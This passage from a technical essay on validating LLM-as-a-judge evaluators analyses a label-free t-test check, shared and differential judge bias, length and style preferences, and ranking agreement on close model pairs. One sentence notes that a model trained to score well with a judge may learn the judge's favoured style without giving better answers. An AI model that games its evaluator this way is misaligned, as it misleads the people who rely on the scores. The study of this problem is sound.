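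| Distance | Mean p, L1 | Mean p, L5 | Mean p, L10 | L1 passes | L5 passes | L10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

For L10, the calculated means are 0.29, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, and the simulated values are 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.01. For L1 at distance 1, the calculation gives 0.08 and the simulation 0.07.

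The team does not say which t-test it used, but the published numbers fit a paired, one-sided test and noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. A two-sided test would give L10 an average p-value of 0.41 at distance 1, far above the 0.29 in the paper. If the 5 in N(0,5) were a variance and not a standard deviation, L10's average would be only 0.12. With an unpaired test, the good judge, L1, would average about 0.14 at distance 1, twice the value in the paper, even if the true scores of the items varied with a standard deviation of just 2 points.

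The formula fits the judges in between less well. At distance 1, it gives 0.14 for L2 and 0.17 for L3, while the simulation gives 0.08 and 0.11. It is also higher than the simulation for L4 to L9, by 0.01 to 0.05. Chance may explain part of this. The simulated values jump from 0.11 for L3 to 0.19 for L4 and then barely change up to L7, although each judge has eight more noisy items than the one before. This unevenness suggests that each value averages too few tests for its second decimal to be reliable. But the formula is too high for all of these judges, so it may also miss some detail of the simulation. The discrepancies are too small to change the pattern.

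### One test instead of an average

A project that uses the label-free check runs it once, on one pair of models and one benchmark, so it gets a single p-value rather than an average.

At distance 2, L10's average p-value in the published table is 0.13, well above the 0.05 threshold, but by the formula this judge still passes 46% of the time. At distance 3, its average p-value is 0.05, but its median is 0.01 and it passes three times in four. The published averages therefore make the t-test look somewhat better at catching poor judges than it would be for a team that can run it only once.

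The averages also understate how well the good judge does. At distance 1, no judge has an average p-value below 0.05, but L1 would pass the test 62% of the time.

A pass is most informative at distance 1, where L1 is 3.2 times as likely to pass as L10. The ratio falls to 2.1 at distance 2, 1.3 at distance 3 and 1.1 at distance 4. If a tester starts with even odds between L1, the best of the ten judges, and L10, the worst, a pass at distance 1 makes it 76% likely that the judge is L1. This is only modest evidence, given that the two judges' typical errors differ by a factor of more than three. A single pass is almost useless for telling apart neighbours such as L5 and L6.

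### The range in which the test separates the judges

The best judge, L1, passes the significance test four times in five, the power researchers conventionally aim for, when the two models are 1.3 apart. The worst judge, L10, needs a distance of 3.25 to pass as often. Well below 1.3, even L1 often fails, and well above 3.25, even L10 nearly always passes. The test is therefore most useful for telling good judges from poor ones between these distances, where L1 passes more than four times in five and L10 less often than that.

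| Items | L1 passes 80% of the time at | L10 passes 80% of the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | distance 2.9 | distance 6.9 |
| 100 | distance 1.3 | distance 3.25 |
| 400 | distance 0.6 | distance 1.6 |

With 100 items, the range of gaps runs from 0.65 to about 1.6 points on the scale from 0 to 30, equivalent to 0.13 to 0.33 points on a seven-point scale like the one Froimovich and colleagues use. A tester could learn much about the judge from a pass only if they already knew that the better model leads by roughly a fifth of a point rather than half a point. Someone without labels cannot know this.

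The number of items matters just as much. With 400 items the whole range is lower, and its upper end, 1.6, is close to the lower end for 100 items. At distance 2, L10 passes a little less than half the time on 100 items and 92% of the time on 400. The team's finding that every judge reaches significance beyond distance 2 is therefore specific to benchmarks of 100 items. On 25 items, L10 would fail more often than it passed even at distance 4.

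At distances beyond the upper end, the judges' scores still differ, but the p-values no longer show it. At distance 10, the expected t is 13.7 for L1 and 7.2 for L10. The paper reports both p-values as 0.00 because it gives only two decimals, and more decimals would hardly help a tester who only checks whether p is below 0.05. A table of t-statistics for the same simulation would have shown a difference between L1 and L10 in every row.

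The separation between the judges would shrink as the distance grows, though. L1's expected t is 2.5 times L10's at distance 1 and 1.9 times at distance 10, because the 0.75d term in the formula grows with distance and is the same for every judge.

### Are real models as alike as the virtual ones?

At distance 1, two virtual models differ by exactly one point on nearly every item. Amram and colleagues wanted to imitate successive versions of one model, and this may be reasonable for a minor update. But it keeps σ_Δ, the spread of the true differences, very small, so the judge's own noise dominates the result. These are close to the best conditions for telling judges apart with a t-test.

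Human scores from the same group suggest that the gaps between real models are much less even. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025), six models explained the same 25 pieces of COBOL code, and seven experts scored the explanations from 1 to 7. For each piece of code, a single expert scored all the models' explanations.

Two of the six models, M1 and M6, tied with an average of 5.08, but they received equal marks on only ten of the 25 pieces of code. On one piece M1 scored 6 and M6 scored 2, and on another M1 scored 2 and M6 scored 5. The differences between their marks have a standard deviation of 1.35 points, or 6.8 points when stretched to a scale from 0 to 30. In the simulation, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.9 for two models at distance 1, and two models at distance zero would be identical.

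Replacing the simulation's own spread with 6.8 in the formula, while leaving the judges unchanged, makes the variance of the differences 52 for L1 and 86 for L10, so L1's expected t is only 1.3 times L10's. L1 now passes 80% of the time at distance 3.6 and L10 at distance 4.6, so the range in which the test separates the best judge from the worst shrinks from two steps to one. L1 is at most about 1.4 times as likely to pass as L10 at any distance, compared with 3.2 times in the original design.

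This calculation is rough, because some of the spread must come from experts marking inconsistently, and explaining code is a different task from translating it. If half the variance were due to the experts, L1 would be at most 1.7 times as likely to pass as L10, which is still not much. I think this supports the team's conclusion better than their own table does. In the table, the t-test works at short distances, but partly because the virtual models are so closely related.

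The same marks give some idea of how far apart real models are. The best and worst of the six differ by 0.88 points, or almost nine steps in the simulation. With only 25 items, the standard error of that difference is 0.29 points, or about three steps, so the true distance could well be six or twelve steps. Either would be far outside the useful range for a benchmark of 100 items. A tester looking for two models of clearly different quality would naturally pick a pair like this one, and L10 would almost certainly pass.

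### How bad is the worst judge?

L10 passes because its errors on the 80 items it scores badly average out, which happens because the simulation adds them to the true score. The 20 items it scores well make little difference. If L10 had high noise on all 100 items, the distance at which it passes four times in five would rise only from 3.25 to 3.6.

A judge that scores at random would still pass only 5% of the time, and its p-values would average 0.50 at every distance. If Amram and colleagues had included such a judge, it would have stood out increasingly towards the bottom of the table, where the other ten become indistinguishable. Their conclusion that the test cannot tell judges apart therefore holds only when every judge's scores track quality to some degree.

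Fandina and colleagues did include a random judge when they tested a different measure, one that compares judges with human experts. They scored two real judges built on Llama models and two simulated ones. One simulated judge gave random marks from 1 to 7. The other copied the experts' marks but moved a tenth of them up or down by one point. On an alignment score from 0 to 1, the near-copy got 0.87, the real judges 0.76 and 0.74, and the random judge 0.59.

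The random judge gets more than halfway to perfect agreement by chance, but without it in the results, a reader might take 0.74 as three quarters of the way there. LaaJMeter's t-test table doesn't include a random judge. A column for one, with p-values near 0.50, would have shown readers what results to expect from a worthless judge and how far L10's results are from those.

### What the virtual judges leave out

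The simulation covers one use case, and its settings come from the team's experience with judges of translated code. The team does not report fitting the noise size, or the split into 20 simple and 80 harder items, to any particular judge's errors. Different settings would shift the useful range of distances. For instance, if the high noise were 2.5 points instead of 5, L10 would pass four times in five at a distance of about 1.7 with 100 items, and a distance of 2 would be too wide to expose it.

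The virtual judges can also give scores that real judges can't. The team kept the models' true scores between 0 and 30, but the formula for the judges' scores has no such limits, so L10 may give 34 to an answer worth 29. A real judge can't go above 30, so its errors can lower the score of an excellent answer but hardly raise it. Near the top of the scale, this would shrink both the noise and the gap between two good models, and no judge in the simulation shrinks gaps.

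The most important omission in LaaJMeter is bias toward one of the two compared models. The simulated biases apply to sets of items, so they raise or lower both models' scores together. No virtual judge prefers longer translations, the style of one of the models, or the output of a model from its own family. Such a preference would make the average gap in a judge's scores differ from the true gap, and could produce a significant result by itself.

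## What if the judge is biased rather than noisy?

Noise affects only the denominator of the expected t, whereas a preference for one of the two models changes the numerator. Suppose a judge scores the better model's answers b₁ points too high on average and the weaker model's answers b₂ points too high. The mean difference between its scores is then Δ + b₁ − b₂, and the expected t becomes

δ = √n·(Δ + b₁ − b₂) / √(σ_Δ² + 2σ_J²)

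If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the judge has a shared bias, which cancels as it did in LaaJMeter. If they differ, the judge has a differential bias of b₁ − b₂, which the test counts as part of the gap.

The table applies this formula to the good judge from the earlier example, which has a noise of 1 point, when the true gap between the models is half a point. A model "wins" if its scores are significantly higher in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The judge in the last row has the same noise but ignores quality. It gives the better model's answers half a point more on average because they are longer, and this bonus varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1 point, like the true differences in quality.

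| Bias | Mean difference | Better model wins, 100 items | Better model wins, 400 items | Weaker model wins, 100 items | Weaker model wins, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 points for both models | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 for the better model | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 for the weaker model | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
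| 0.75 for the weaker model | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Ignores quality, 0.5 for the better model | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### Shared bias cancels

Two real judges can differ almost entirely by a bias that shifts every model's score by about the same amount. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then had each of the five score all the answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash gave every model between 1.1 and 1.3 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. At least one of these judges must be off by more than half a point, but they found almost the same gap between the best model and the worst, 2.72 points for one judge and 2.69 for the other.

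A bias that affects both models equally can also stay hidden when the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2024) describes each judge by the probability that it gives the correct verdict and by its leniency, the probability that it says "correct" in the remaining cases. These were 0.66 and 0.99 for Llama2-70B, and 0.68 and 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B. Llama2-70B would therefore accept 34% of wrong answers and JudgeLM-7B 6%. But leniency raises the acceptance rate for right and wrong answers by the same amount, so it cancels out when a tester compares two models. If one model were right 10 percentage points more often than another, the lenient judge would put it 6.6 points ahead and the strict judge 6.8.

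### Differential bias counts as quality

The judge that ignores quality passes the significance test exactly as often as the good judge. Its scores have the same mean difference and scatter, so its t-statistics have the same distribution, and adding items raises both judges' pass rates equally.

A bias in favour of the better model also makes a judge that does respond to quality pass more often, so it looks like a better judge than it is. The poor judge from the earlier example, with a noise of 5, passes 17% of the time at a gap of half a point. If it also gives the better model an undeserved extra point, it passes 68% of the time.

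*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes pairwise judges with the same structure, in which the probability that a judge prefers model A to model B depends on the difference in the models' ability plus the difference in the judge's affinity for them. One judge's verdicts on two models reveal only the sum of these differences. To separate them, a tester needs other judges or independent information about quality.

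When the bias favours the weaker model, it can hide the gap or reverse it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But the raw verdicts of two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points respectively, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

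Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Mistral Large accepted Gemma's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. On mathematics, where the two models were nearly equal, both judges scored Gemma about 4 points lower, a statistically significant difference. A tester who knew which model was better on biology would rightly reject these judges. But if their preference for Qwen persisted, they could easily pass the same test on another pair in which Qwen was the better model.

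More items strengthen the wrong result. In the table, the judge that overrates the weaker model by 0.75 points names it the winner 42% of the time with 100 items and 89% of the time with 400.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a similar bias in a current judge. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers. The human votes showed a significant preference for one system in 23 pairings. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, reached significance in 14 of these and favoured the same system as the voters in seven. Noise alone would have produced about one significant result across the 23 pairings, so Luna's choices were clearly systematic. It favoured systems from Anthropic much more than the voters did.

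The votes record what visitors like, so an accurate judge could disagree with them. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairings. A tester who tried Luna on only one of its 14 significant pairings would have had an even chance of seeing it pass.

### Why a wide gap helps a biased judge

The label-free check relies on widely separated models, which tend to differ in more than quality. The stronger model may write longer answers, format them more neatly and make fewer grammatical errors. A judge that rewards any of these traits has a differential bias in favour of the stronger model, which raises the judge's expected t.

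Researchers have known about this kind of preference for years. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026, not the 2024 paper of the same name) found that this bias varies between judge model families, and warned that style bias could disadvantage models trained on text with less formatting.

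In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (September 2024), Stephan, Zhu and colleagues tested whether judges prefer stronger models in mathematics, where it is easy to check which answer is right. Eight open models solved problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and also acted as the judges. A judge saw two worked solutions and had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The team showed each pair in both orders to allow for position bias.

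They then looked at the problems where exactly one of the two solutions was correct. For the four largest judges, the difference between the two models' overall performance explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy on these problems (r² > 0.78). Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the much stronger model had the right solution, but was often below 20% when the weaker model had it.

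Bias can make a judge look competent. In an extreme case, a judge might recognise the stronger model's writing and always pick its solution, without checking any of the mathematics. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of the problems, the weaker one solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Exactly one of them is then right on half the problems. The stronger model is the correct one on 80% of those, so the judge is 80% accurate on them. If the weaker model solves 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 63%, although its method is the same. The judge would pass the label-free check after five problems, because picking the stronger model on all five gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

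The real judges were not that bad, but the smaller ones showed a similar contrast. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters preferred the better model in over 90% of pairs. Where exactly one solution was correct, they gave the right verdict only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the judge and the problem set. (With four possible verdicts, guessing would give 25%.)

Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models have a more convincing style. They trained simple classifiers on word frequencies and on sequences of parts of speech. These classifiers cannot follow a calculation, yet they predicted 70% to 75% of the large judges' verdicts. This does not prove that the judges relied on style, because correct and incorrect solutions may also differ in their wording. Another plausible explanation is that judges make the same mistakes as strong models. If a strong model gets a problem wrong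 and a weak one gets it right, the problem may invite an error that the judge makes too. Under either explanation, the judge's errors favour the stronger model.

### Later work on strong models' mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured separately how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it rejects wrong ones. They had 15 models check one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks. The judges accepted most right answers regardless of which model had produced them, but their success at catching errors depended heavily on which model had made them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

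The team's case studies suggest why. A weak model often contradicts itself, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. In a larger sample, the share of solutions with surface errors such as self-contradictions fell as the models became more capable.

These rejection rates are enough to change the result of a comparison, because the judge separates the models more clearly when it accepts more of the stronger one's wrong solutions. Suppose the strong model is right on 70% of problems and the weak one on 50%, and the judge accepts 95% of right solutions from both. With the rejection rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, the judge accepts 91% of the strong model's solutions and 64% of the weak model's, a gap of 28 points before rounding. If it rejected the strong model's wrong solutions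 as often as the weak model's, it would accept 76% of the strong model's solutions, and the gap would be only 13 points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern in judges that mostly ranked models correctly. The small judge Llama-3.1-8B accepted too many wrong answers from models of every level, which is close to a bias shared by all the models. Qwen2.5-72B was much better at rejecting weak models' errors, but was as lenient as the small judge with strong models. The paper attributes this leniency to the stronger models' greater similarity to Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B's bias is therefore more of a problem for the label-free check, even though it is the more capable judge.

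### A judge that rewards length

The better model doesn't necessarily give longer answers. Arawjo gives the example of a student building an app for practising job interviews. The app writes feedback after each session, which the student finds long-winded, so they add about two dozen rules for plain writing to its instructions. An LLM judge then scores the old and new feedback on 60 sessions from 0 to 25.

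Arawjo simulated the scores so that the true effect would be known. The new feedback is 1.5 points better, but it is also shorter, and the simulated judge adds 1.3 points for each standard deviation of length. In the published run, the judge's scores gave an estimated gain of −0.08 points (95% confidence interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the student would have concluded that the rules made no difference. Over 60 simulated runs, the estimated gain averaged 0.24 points, so the judge's preference for length removed about five sixths of the real improvement.

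The student marked 15 items per version, and these marks agreed well with the judge's (the intraclass correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). This high agreement did not reveal the bias, but using the same marks to correct the comparison brought the estimate back to 1.43 points.

The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.53 points. An unbiased judge with that standard error would pass a one-sided test 88% of the time. Arawjo's judge, with its average difference of 0.24, would pass about 12% of the time. If the better version had been the longer one by the same amount, the average difference would have been about 2.8 points in its favor, and the judge would have passed almost every time. Whether this judge passes therefore depends mainly on which version is longer.

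In another of Arawjo's examples, a small bias makes a nonexistent difference look significant. Six LLM judges scored 860 real student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged the judges' scores. Trained human raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges were 0.15 points too generous to one topic and 0.06 points too harsh on another. These biases were enough to give p = 0.0002, even though the judges agreed respectably well with the human scores (weighted kappa = 0.66).

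### How far surface form can go

Researchers often validate judges on public sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is already marked. Chen and colleagues tested how many of these labels simple predictors could match without understanding the answers, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. On the four of their five public sets that contain pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, with the highest figure for human votes on MT-Bench.

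Surface form therefore helps predict which answer people prefer, but the relationship may not hold from one dataset to another. RewardBench's makers tried to keep judges from scoring well by favoring long answers. Chen and colleagues found that they had overcorrected, since choosing the shorter answer gave the right label for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, which presents each answer at three levels of style, was the hardest to predict from surface form, at 55%.

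The same study tested whether judges notice changes in substance, using small edits to scientific claims. Some edits made a claim go further than its evidence, for instance by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by deleting "may". Others changed only the formatting, word order or tone. Three people independently decided which edits changed what the claim asserted.

Seven judges graded each version. The team set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of these edits but changed it on only 32% of the edits that altered the substance. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed it on 56%. Judges most often missed the deletion of a cautious word, which they detected 21% of the time.

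A judge that misses two thirds of such changes still responds to substance, since it reacts to these changes almost six times as often as to irrelevant edits. With enough items, that would be enough for a significant result. The finding is more worrying in combination with the surface predictors, because two models from different generations will differ in both substance and surface form, and a judge may separate them mainly by surface form.

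Not all judges reward length, however. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges in which verbosity bias was below 0.011. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers gained nothing when the judges followed a detailed marking scheme. The judges also showed almost no preference for their own model family. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers an average of 0.886. The study used only one model per family, so it cannot rule out self-preference in general, but its results suggest that the size of a differential bias depends on the judge's setup as well as on the judge itself.

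### When is a preference for style harmless?

Stephan and colleagues point out that a preference for stronger models is not necessarily a problem when ranking models, because it pushes the ranking in the right direction. If better models nearly always write in a certain style, style is evidence of quality, and a judge that uses it may rank models more accurately than one that ignores it. The ranking is correct on average as long as Δ + b₁ − b₂ is positive. A bias towards the better model therefore only helps, and a bias towards the weaker one doesn't change the order if it is smaller than the gap.

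The argument fails when the judge has to assess single answers. Stephan and colleagues used the judges to choose between two solutions to each problem. Even with the best judge for this purpose, the chosen solutions were on average only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the stronger model's. Choosing can improve on the stronger model only on problems where only the weaker model is right, and a preference for the stronger model cannot help on those.

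A judge that favors style also fails when well-written answers are poor in substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models wrote legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. The judgments at first looked legally sound even to the examiners, who found the style and language exceptionally good, but the legal analysis was shallow and some of the cited statutes did not exist. A developer can cause the same problem by training a model to score well with a judge, since the model may learn the style the judge rewards without learning to give better answers.

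In what is probably the most common failure, a tester accepts a judge because it separates two models that are 3 points apart, where the better model also writes longer answers. A developer then uses the judge to compare two versions of a single model. The new version is 0.2 points better but more concise, and the judge deducts 0.5 points for the shorter answers, so it scores the new version 0.3 points lower on average. If this judge is as noisy as the good judge, the old version scores significantly higher 53% of the time on 100 items and 97% of the time on 400.

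## Do real judges also look better when the models are far apart?

LaaJMeter sets the true quality of its virtual models. Researchers can't do that for real models, but they can use human rankings as a substitute. They can then compare how often a judge agrees with people on close pairs of models and on distant ones. Most real judges agree with people more often when the models are further apart. Researchers disagree about how much the poor results on close pairs matter.

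### Kendall's τ

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ (tau), which compares them pair by pair. If P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other. Four models, for example, form six pairs. If a judge's ranking differs from the human one on a single pair, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which here is 83%. (When there are ties, a variant called τ-b adjusts the denominator.)

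τ gives every pair of models equal weight, whether the two are close in quality or far apart. A few very weak models therefore raise τ, because each is easy to rank against every good model.

### AlpacaEval on close pairs

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Preview. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, and the length-controlled version corrects this score for the judge's preference for long answers. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on comparisons between answers) use AlpacaEval as their only evaluation.

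Much of AlpacaEval's reputation comes from its close match with Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues noticed that this match was measured across models of very different ability, whereas developers mostly compare nearly equal models. They therefore recalculated τ using only pairs of models whose scores differed by less than a set margin. Their table also covers Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by win rate, and MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers from 1 to 10.

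| Pairs included | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.869 | 0.773 | 0.788 |
| Under 10 points apart | 0.730 | 0.470 | 0.788 |
| Under 5 points | 0.517 | 0.325 | 0.788 |
| Under 2 points | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.746 |
| Under 1 point | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.583 |
| Under 0.5 points | 0.263 | −0.083 | 0.349 |

Recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and 0.5 points on MT-Bench. At those margins, τ is 0.196 for AlpacaEval, 0.207 for Arena-Hard and 0.349 for MT-Bench, so the benchmarks rank only 60%, 60% and 67% of pairs in the same order as the Arena. Over all pairs, AlpacaEval matches the Arena's order on 93%.

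The result also holds with reference models other than GPT-4 Preview. Xu and colleagues scored 46 models against 20 other reference models, sorted into four tiers of ability. The average τ for each tier was between 0.71 and 0.75 over all pairs, and between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart.

The method comes from research on automatic summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. Its τ with human rankings was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. For pairs of systems less than half a point apart, which was the average improvement that papers reported, τ was 0.08 and 0.0. They concluded that such a crude measure had done well because of the easy pairs. The τ of BERTScore, a more sophisticated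 measure, fell from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

### The same errors at every distance

A fall like AlpacaEval's can occur even if the judge is just as accurate when the models are close. Suppose the difference between two models' AlpacaEval scores is the true difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, whatever the distance. If true differences of all sizes are equally common, a pair whose scores differ by x points is in the right order with probability Φ(x/4). Averaging this probability over all pairs less than 2 points apart gives 60%, or a τ of 0.20. For pairs less than 5 and less than 10 points apart, τ would be 0.44 and 0.68.

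Xu and colleagues found 0.196, 0.517 and 0.730, so a single error size roughly accounts for the fall as the gap narrows to 2 points. Below 2 points, the calculation gives lower values than they found. As in the t-test, the noise stays the same and the result changes with the gap.

Part of that error comes from having only 805 prompts. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 2.3 points, or less if both models tend to win on the same prompts. So the choice of prompts could easily produce a lead of 2 points, even if the judge made no mistakes.

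Xu and colleagues select close pairs by the evaluator's own scores, which also lowers τ. As the margin between the scores shrinks, τ would approach zero for any evaluator that makes even small errors. Selecting pairs this way is still right for a developer who has only the evaluator's scores, but in the label-free check, the tester chooses the models by their real quality.

### Retrieval systems

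*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) also reports a large fall, with systems selected by human judgments instead. The data came from a 2024 evaluation in which search systems had to find relevant passages for a set of queries. Human assessors and an LLM judge called UMBRELA both marked the passages, and the two rankings of 75 systems based on these marks had a τ of 0.89. Other researchers had taken this as evidence that the LLM could replace the assessors.

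Among the top 60 systems, which exclude the 15 worst, τ was 0.85. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, meaning that UMBRELA put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The top 60 form 1,770 pairs, and only 190 of these are within the top 20. The two values of τ imply that UMBRELA's error rate on the other 1,580 pairs was about 5%. Those pairs largely determine the τ of 0.85, but a researcher who wants to beat the best existing system cares mostly about the 190.

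A team including Clarke and Dietz's colleagues at Waterloo tried to game the evaluation by ranking the passages in its submission with LLM judgments of relevance. UMBRELA placed the system fifth, while the human assessors placed it 28th. This differential bias is large enough to outweigh a considerable gap in quality, but it cannot explain the 0.51, because a system in 28th place is not among the top 20.

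### Pairs with a known better answer

Human rankings contain errors, which constructed answers avoid. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) used ten synthetic tasks with five requirements each. For each task they built a ladder of answers, where each answer meets one more requirement than the one below it and keeps all the earlier ones. The higher of two answers is therefore better by construction, and the gap is the number of steps between them. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, and ties counted as misses.

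| Judge | Better answer chosen at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% |

Someone who tested only the widest gap would conclude that the judges were equally good. The widest gap also has only ten pairs, one per task, so the perfect scores there are based on 20 verdicts per judge.

Usami and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same number of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B never called a tie, and in 58 of 60 such pairs it chose the same position in both presentation orders. A judge that relies on position when there is no gap can therefore still be right every time when the gap is large. Qwen2.5-14B, the only judge with a perfect score at the smallest gap, also named a winner in 99% of its verdicts on these equal pairs.

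On close pairs, a judge's score depends on how readily it calls a tie as well as how well it can detect a difference. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, it stopped picking winners between equal answers, but its success at the smallest gap fell from 94% to 50% because it called ties instead. The ladder is an exploratory experiment with artificial tasks, and a missing requirement may be easier to spot than a subtle weakness in a real answer.

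A judge can still do poorly when the items it compares are far apart. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, rank pairs of candidates by a scientific property with known true values. The model was close to chance on similar candidates and right only 65% to 66% of the time on pairs with the largest gaps in true value. Even so, with 100 of these large-gap pairs, it would pass a significance test about nine times in ten.

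Han and Kim's study of five judges, which showed GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems, also provides an exception. For the 23 pairs of systems on which voters split at least 60 to 40, they measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with 100 verdicts each. Its τ with the human ranking of all nine systems was 0.17, compared with 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. Comparing systems that are far apart may therefore still reveal a judge whose bias favors the system voters like less, even though it would reveal hardly any judges that are only noisy.

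### Errors in the human ranking

When a judge and a human ranking disagree about two nearly equal models, the human ranking may be wrong rather than the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates. But human raters agreed with each other only 81% of the time over all pairs, so 70% on the hardest pairs may not be far below how often two people would agree on them.

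Suppose a human ranking orders 75% of the close pairs correctly. A perfect judge would agree with it on 75% of them, giving a τ of 0.50. A judge that orders 80% of the pairs correctly, with errors unrelated to those in the ranking, would agree with it on 65%, giving a τ of 0.30. If the ranking had no errors, this second judge's τ would be 0.60.

Human rankings of close models can be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing three in every 100,000 votes can change which model is first on Chatbot Arena. They chose the most influential votes, and removing as many at random would have far less effect. Still, so few votes could change the top place only if the leading models were almost level. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that two human rankings of the same summarization systems,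 each based on a different sample of about 100 documents, would have a τ of only 0.80 to 0.85, even over all pairs, including systems that are far apart. Clarke and Dietz, whose data included human judgments for only 27 queries, accept that some of the disagreement among the top systems may be statistical noise.

Han and Kim's results point to noise in individual votes too. For eight of the 23 pairs, it took samples of 50 or more human votes to settle on the right direction, where Haiku and Flash-Lite usually needed 25 verdicts. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of conversations, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may have made odd choices. When results were combined for each pair of systems, which averages out odd votes, all three judges were wrong about only one pair.

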